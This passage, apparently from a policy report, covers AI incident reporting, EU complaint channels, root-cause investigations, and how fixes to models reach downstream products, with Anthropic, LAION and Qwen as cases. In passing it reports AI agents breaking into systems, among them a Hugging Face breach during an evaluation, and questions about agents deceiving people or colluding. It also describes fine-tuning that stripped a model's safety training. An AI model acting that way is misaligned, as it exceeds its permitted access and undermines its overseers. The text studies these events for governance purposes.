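Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting because the law's definition is narrow. The breach killed and injured nobody, its known damage was far from catastrophic, and it began during an evaluation. The last reason is somewhat debatable because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not deception. Even without that reason, the law would have required a report only if OpenAI concluded that the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A reporting law based on past harm can easily miss incidents that warn of worse harm.

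The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. The separate duty for high-risk systems will matter in practice only from December 2027, when the delayed rules on those systems start to apply.

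Even if every company obeyed these laws, A would have no legal duty to tell the authorities about the wrong deadlines. D's best chance of a prompt warning is therefore a contract that requires C to pass on known faults within a fixed number of days. C would need the same promise from A.

### How C or D can complain in the EU

A downstream company whose supplier ignores a report can now complain to the AI Office. The European Commission has opened three channels, which 高 describes:

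- **Downstream providers** can complain that a model's provider has failed to meet its obligations on matters such as technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity.
- **Any person or organisation** can report a suspected breach that falls within the AI Office's exclusive powers.
- **People who work with AI providers** can report possible breaches confidentially through a whistleblower tool.

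C can use the channel for downstream providers, but only to complain about a breach of the Act, and a model that quotes the wrong leaflet does not necessarily breach it. C would have a stronger case if A had known that the model tends to rely on a single source and had left this out of the documentation it owes to downstream providers. The AI Office could then demand the records that A had refused to give C.

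D's position is weaker because it may not count as a downstream provider of A's model. It could use the public channel or ask C to complain on its behalf, but C might hesitate to accuse a supplier on which its whole product depends. The confidential tool could help an engineer at A who knew that the company had suppressed a report.

A complaint about C's package or D's use of it would usually go to a national authority. By March 2026, only eight of the EU's 27 countries had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. A customer in one of the other countries might not know where to send a complaint.

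### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

A quick response can still fix the wrong thing. If A assumed that the bank's leaflet had caused the wrong answers, it would close D's report without checking its own update. Serious incidents carry the same risk. Anthropic first treated its models' break-ins mainly as an operational failure and later blamed the models' recklessness.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, METR proposed a procedure for investigating such cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log every incident in which an agent clearly violates its developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR's Frontier Risk Report had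 already documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a company would probably have to choose which ones to investigate.

Part of the investigation would examine what the agent did, which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive anyone, whether copies of the model worked together, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause in the model's training, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. They would also ask whether the company's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes.

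Answering these questions takes more access than most evaluators receive. METR's list includes permission to run every model involved, complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour. Such searches could show only that similar behaviour appeared during training. To test whether certain data caused the behaviour, the most thorough investigation would also include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

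The investigation at OpenAI that August met only part of this standard, because Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model or examine its training.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner. The most useful early facts for a downstream company would be which models were involved and under what conditions. If its own product used one of those models, the company could switch off the riskiest features while the investigators looked for the cause.

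## Getting a fix to every affected product and checking it

Suppose A works out why its latest model version tends to quote one source where it used to quote two, and trains a corrected version. Bank D's customers won't benefit until that version reaches the assistant, and A controls few of the remaining steps.

### Four routes for a correction

The route depends on how a product uses A's model.

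| Route | Who can apply the fix | Who can tell that the product needs it | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model that the provider updates in place | The provider, for all its customers at once | The provider, if its monitoring works; otherwise customers who notice bad answers | The provider, by checking every server; a customer, only by testing its own product |
| Fixed version that a customer has pinned | The customer, by switching to a newer version | A; the customer, if A announces the fault or the customer's own tests find it | The customer, from the version label and a new test |
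| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs a copy | Anyone who sees A's warning or tests the copy | Whoever runs the copy, by comparing the file's hash with A's |
| Derivative model | The company that made it, then everyone who uses it | Its maker, if the maker knows the parent model and hears of the fault | Its maker and their customers, by testing |

Updating a hosted model in place is the quickest way to deliver a fix because customers don't have to do anything. But they also can't refuse the update, so a new fault reaches them as quickly as a fix would. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test of whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, in which its score dropped from 84% to 51% within three months.

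To avoid such surprises, a company can pin a version by asking the provider for the same dated version every time. But a pinned version keeps its faults, and moving to a new one takes work. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that an application built around one model's quirks can be costly to move elsewhere. Some of those quirks may be undocumented, such as a way of formatting answers that a prompt depends on. The provider can force the move by retiring the old version, but this may break products that aren't ready.

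A has the least control over weights that people have downloaded. It can publish a corrected file and a warning, but it can't change existing copies and may not know who has them.

A derivative model adds another step because C's fine-tuned model is a separate set of weights. C has to repeat its fine-tuning on A's corrected version, and B then has to replace the model it serves. If C's fine-tuning is stored as an adapter, a small file of changes to the original weights, C can't assume the old adapter will work properly with the corrected model. D would have to wait for A, C and B in turn, even though D only uses a hosted service.

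### Claude's faults in August and September 2025

Even a company that hosts its own model can take weeks to correct a fault, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes. In early August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Claude. Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August. It found three faults in the systems that run its models. One also affected customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

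| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Platforms | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Anthropic's own, Bedrock and Vertex AI | Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished the rollout on its own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September, but not yet on Bedrock |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious errors in code | Anthropic's own | Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September |
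| Word selection | 25–26 August | Claude sometimes overlooked the likeliest next word | Anthropic's own | Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the fault worse, and two days later it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server, so some users fared much worse than others.

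Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints looked random. Staff did not immediately connect the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's change.

A weekly test by a customer such as D could have missed the routing fault too. At a rate of 0.8%, about four of D's 500 test questions would have gone to the wrong servers, and Claude might have answered those correctly anyway. Pinning a version would not have protected D either, because the fault was in the servers, not the model.

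How long the correction took depends on what counts as the end. A status notice, quoted on 9 September in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), dated the routing fault from 5 August to 4 September, or 30 days, and called it resolved. A later Anthropic notice, *Model output quality* (2025), stated on 12 September that the company saw no ongoing issues. But the rollout to Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI took until 16 September, 42 days after the fault began. Bedrock customers, affected since 12 August, were still waiting for the full rollout on 17 September, when Anthropic marked the whole incident as resolved.

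The remaining errors were probably few. But if C had bought Claude through Bedrock and closed its investigation after reading the first notice, it would have stopped at least eight days too early.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users again complained before Anthropic's own checks found the cause when Claude Code got worse the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products, none of which affected customers who used the models through the API:

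- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long pauses had made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April, after 34 days.
- On 26 March it tried to make the program faster by deleting old reasoning once after an hour's break. A bug made the deletion happen at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed it after 15 days.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude's coding worse. It removed the instruction after four days.

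Anthropic first responded to complaints about the default by making the setting more visible so that users could change it. Most users kept the lower default. C might see the same result if it tried to correct the assistant by asking each client bank to change a setting.

Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the faults at first. Two unrelated experiments hid the memory bug, and the company has since promised that more staff will use the exact public version. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of tests. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. C could easily make the same mistakes if it tested its package in a configuration that no bank uses, or tested a short-answer instruction only on simple questions.

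### How many derivatives a popular model has

Anthropic at least knew which platforms served Claude, whereas the developer of an open model may have to get a fix to thousands of companies and individuals it has never dealt with.

In a report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, and 82,506 of Google's models. Developers added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) reports more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives by the end of November, roughly in line with that rate.

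Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. The difference suggests that counts of the products needing a fix could be unreliable, particularly since most repositories on Hugging Face name no parent model. However, Qwen includes many models, so a fault in one release would affect only some of the derivatives.

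A single release can have a manageable number of derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which analyses 1.86 million models, shows a family tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 with 146 derivatives. If IBM found a fault in Granite 3.1, it could in principle contact the maker of each derivative.

Developers can also derive new models from derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models two or more steps away from the original model. A correction to the original would have to pass through at least two makers to reach those users. If half the makers at each step adopted it, only a quarter of the models two steps away would receive it.

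### LAION-5B and the models trained on it

A fault in training data is even harder to correct, because cleaning a dataset does not change the models already trained on it. LAION, a non-profit, built LAION-5B, an index of 5.8 billion links to online images with captions. It withdrew the index on 19 December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 links led to known or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION also urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspected links.

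LAION (2024) complains that it heard about the report from journalists only a day before publication, although the Observatory had known of the problem for weeks or months. An earlier private warning might have let LAION withdraw the dataset sooner, but withdrawal would not have removed the copies that others had already downloaded.

On 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the withdrawal, LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset. It had removed 2,236 links after comparing its records with lists of hashes from child-protection organisations and from David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report. Many of these links were probably already dead. The comparison could find only material that those organisations knew about by July 2024.

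LAION also gave people with old copies a safe way to clean them, by comparing them with the new version and deleting any entries that the new version lacks. The new version also leaves out tens of millions of mostly harmless entries, so the comparison doesn't reveal which links led to illegal images. This is a useful design for a correction that strangers have to apply themselves, but LAION can't count how many of them did.

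The models were slower to change. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion remained on Hugging Face until the day before the cleaned dataset came out. Stanford had called this version the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. The company Runway removed it days after a researcher asked why it was still available, and described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained models. Thiel praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery.

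The original report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), had already made recommendations about such models. Runway's removal of the model did not delete copies on other people's computers, and nobody had a complete list of the image generators derived from Stable Diffusion.

Other withdrawn datasets have stayed in use. In 2021 Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan published an analysis of nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces or people. The creators had withdrawn two of the datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, in 2019, but researchers kept using both, partly through modified copies that others had made.

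### How a fix can be incomplete

A correction can reach a product without solving the problem. Suppose D sends A 20 questions about deadlines that the assistant got wrong, and A trains the model on the correct answers. The model may then get all 20 right and still fail when a customer words one of them differently.

Fine-tuning can also undo a safeguard. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues removed much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards of the models they tested, though by less. Newer models may hold up better. But if A adds a safeguard to its model and C then fine-tunes that model on banking conversations, A's test results don't show that the safeguard still works in C's version.

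A fix can remove a symptom while hiding its cause. In December 2024 Anthropic found that Claude occasionally dropped the most likely next word when its temperature was set to zero, and added a workaround. Staff removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, which led to one of that summer's three faults. A company that installs a workaround should record its purpose and repeat the original test when removing it.

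A technical fix also leaves earlier harm in place. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish between stopping a harm (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating people for it (reparation) and preventing it in future. D could stop the harm by deleting its old leaflet. To correct it, D would have to find customers who had missed the deadline because of the assistant and let them file late. It might also owe compensation to any whose claims could no longer succeed. A new test for deadline questions would help prevent the same harm in future.

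### How to verify a fix

Whoever verifies a fix needs test cases that its makers have not seen. D's disputes staff could write 150 new questions about deadlines, varying the wording and type of payment. If the corrected assistant answers all of them correctly, D can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 2% (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

D should put the same questions to the faulty version. If that version gets 12% of deadline questions wrong, it should fail about 18 of the 150. If it passes them all, the questions don't trigger the fault, and the corrected version's success on them is little evidence that the fault is fixed. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025, when it suspected that the word-selection bug had affected Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it there. It reversed the change for that model as a precaution.

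D then needs to retest the whole assistant, on every topic and with C's filters and its own documents in place. For example, a model trained to consult several sources might give longer answers, which C's filters might cut off. Each bank that uses C's package would have to do its own retest, much as each hospital would need to check Epic's revised sepsis model for itself.

Finally, someone has to count the products that the fix has reached. For each affected product, the record should show when its operator received the warning, when the change took effect, and the result of a test afterwards. Without separate entries for these, a developer could easily count a product as fixed when it had only emailed the operator.

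### An invented example: corrected in one day, 40% unchanged after 90

Suppose 1,000 products use a faulty model from A. This time, A also offers the model for download. A corrects the model in one day and announces the fix. The table shows the situation 90 days later.

| How the products use the model | Products | Changed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, updated in place | 450 | 450 | 0 |
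| Pinned version | 250 | 100 | 150 |
| Downloaded weights | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Derivative model | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

A can see only the 700 products that use its hosted service, with or without a pinned version. Of these, 550 have changed, so A could honestly report that the fix had reached 79% of the products it knows about, even though it had reached only 60% of all affected products.

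The delay can be measured in product-days, where one product-day is one product having the fault for one day. The day A spent on the correction accounts for 1,000 product-days, and the 400 unchanged products add 400 × 90 = 36,000 over the following 90 days. Finishing the correction in half the time would have saved 500 product-days. Persuading 100 more customers with pinned versions to switch on day 10 would have saved 100 × 80 = 8,000.

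Some of the 600 changed products may still be faulty. Suppose an auditor tests a random 60 of them and six still give the wrong answer, perhaps because of an old document or a filter. The best estimate is that 10% of the changed products remain faulty, so 540 of the original 1,000 work properly. Because the sample is small, the faulty share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%, which would leave between 480 and 570 working products.

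A should also ask how many people use each product. If the 450 products that changed on the first day serve nine in ten customers, the fix reached most people that day. But if a few large banks have pinned the old version, most customers could still be getting the wrong answer on day 90.
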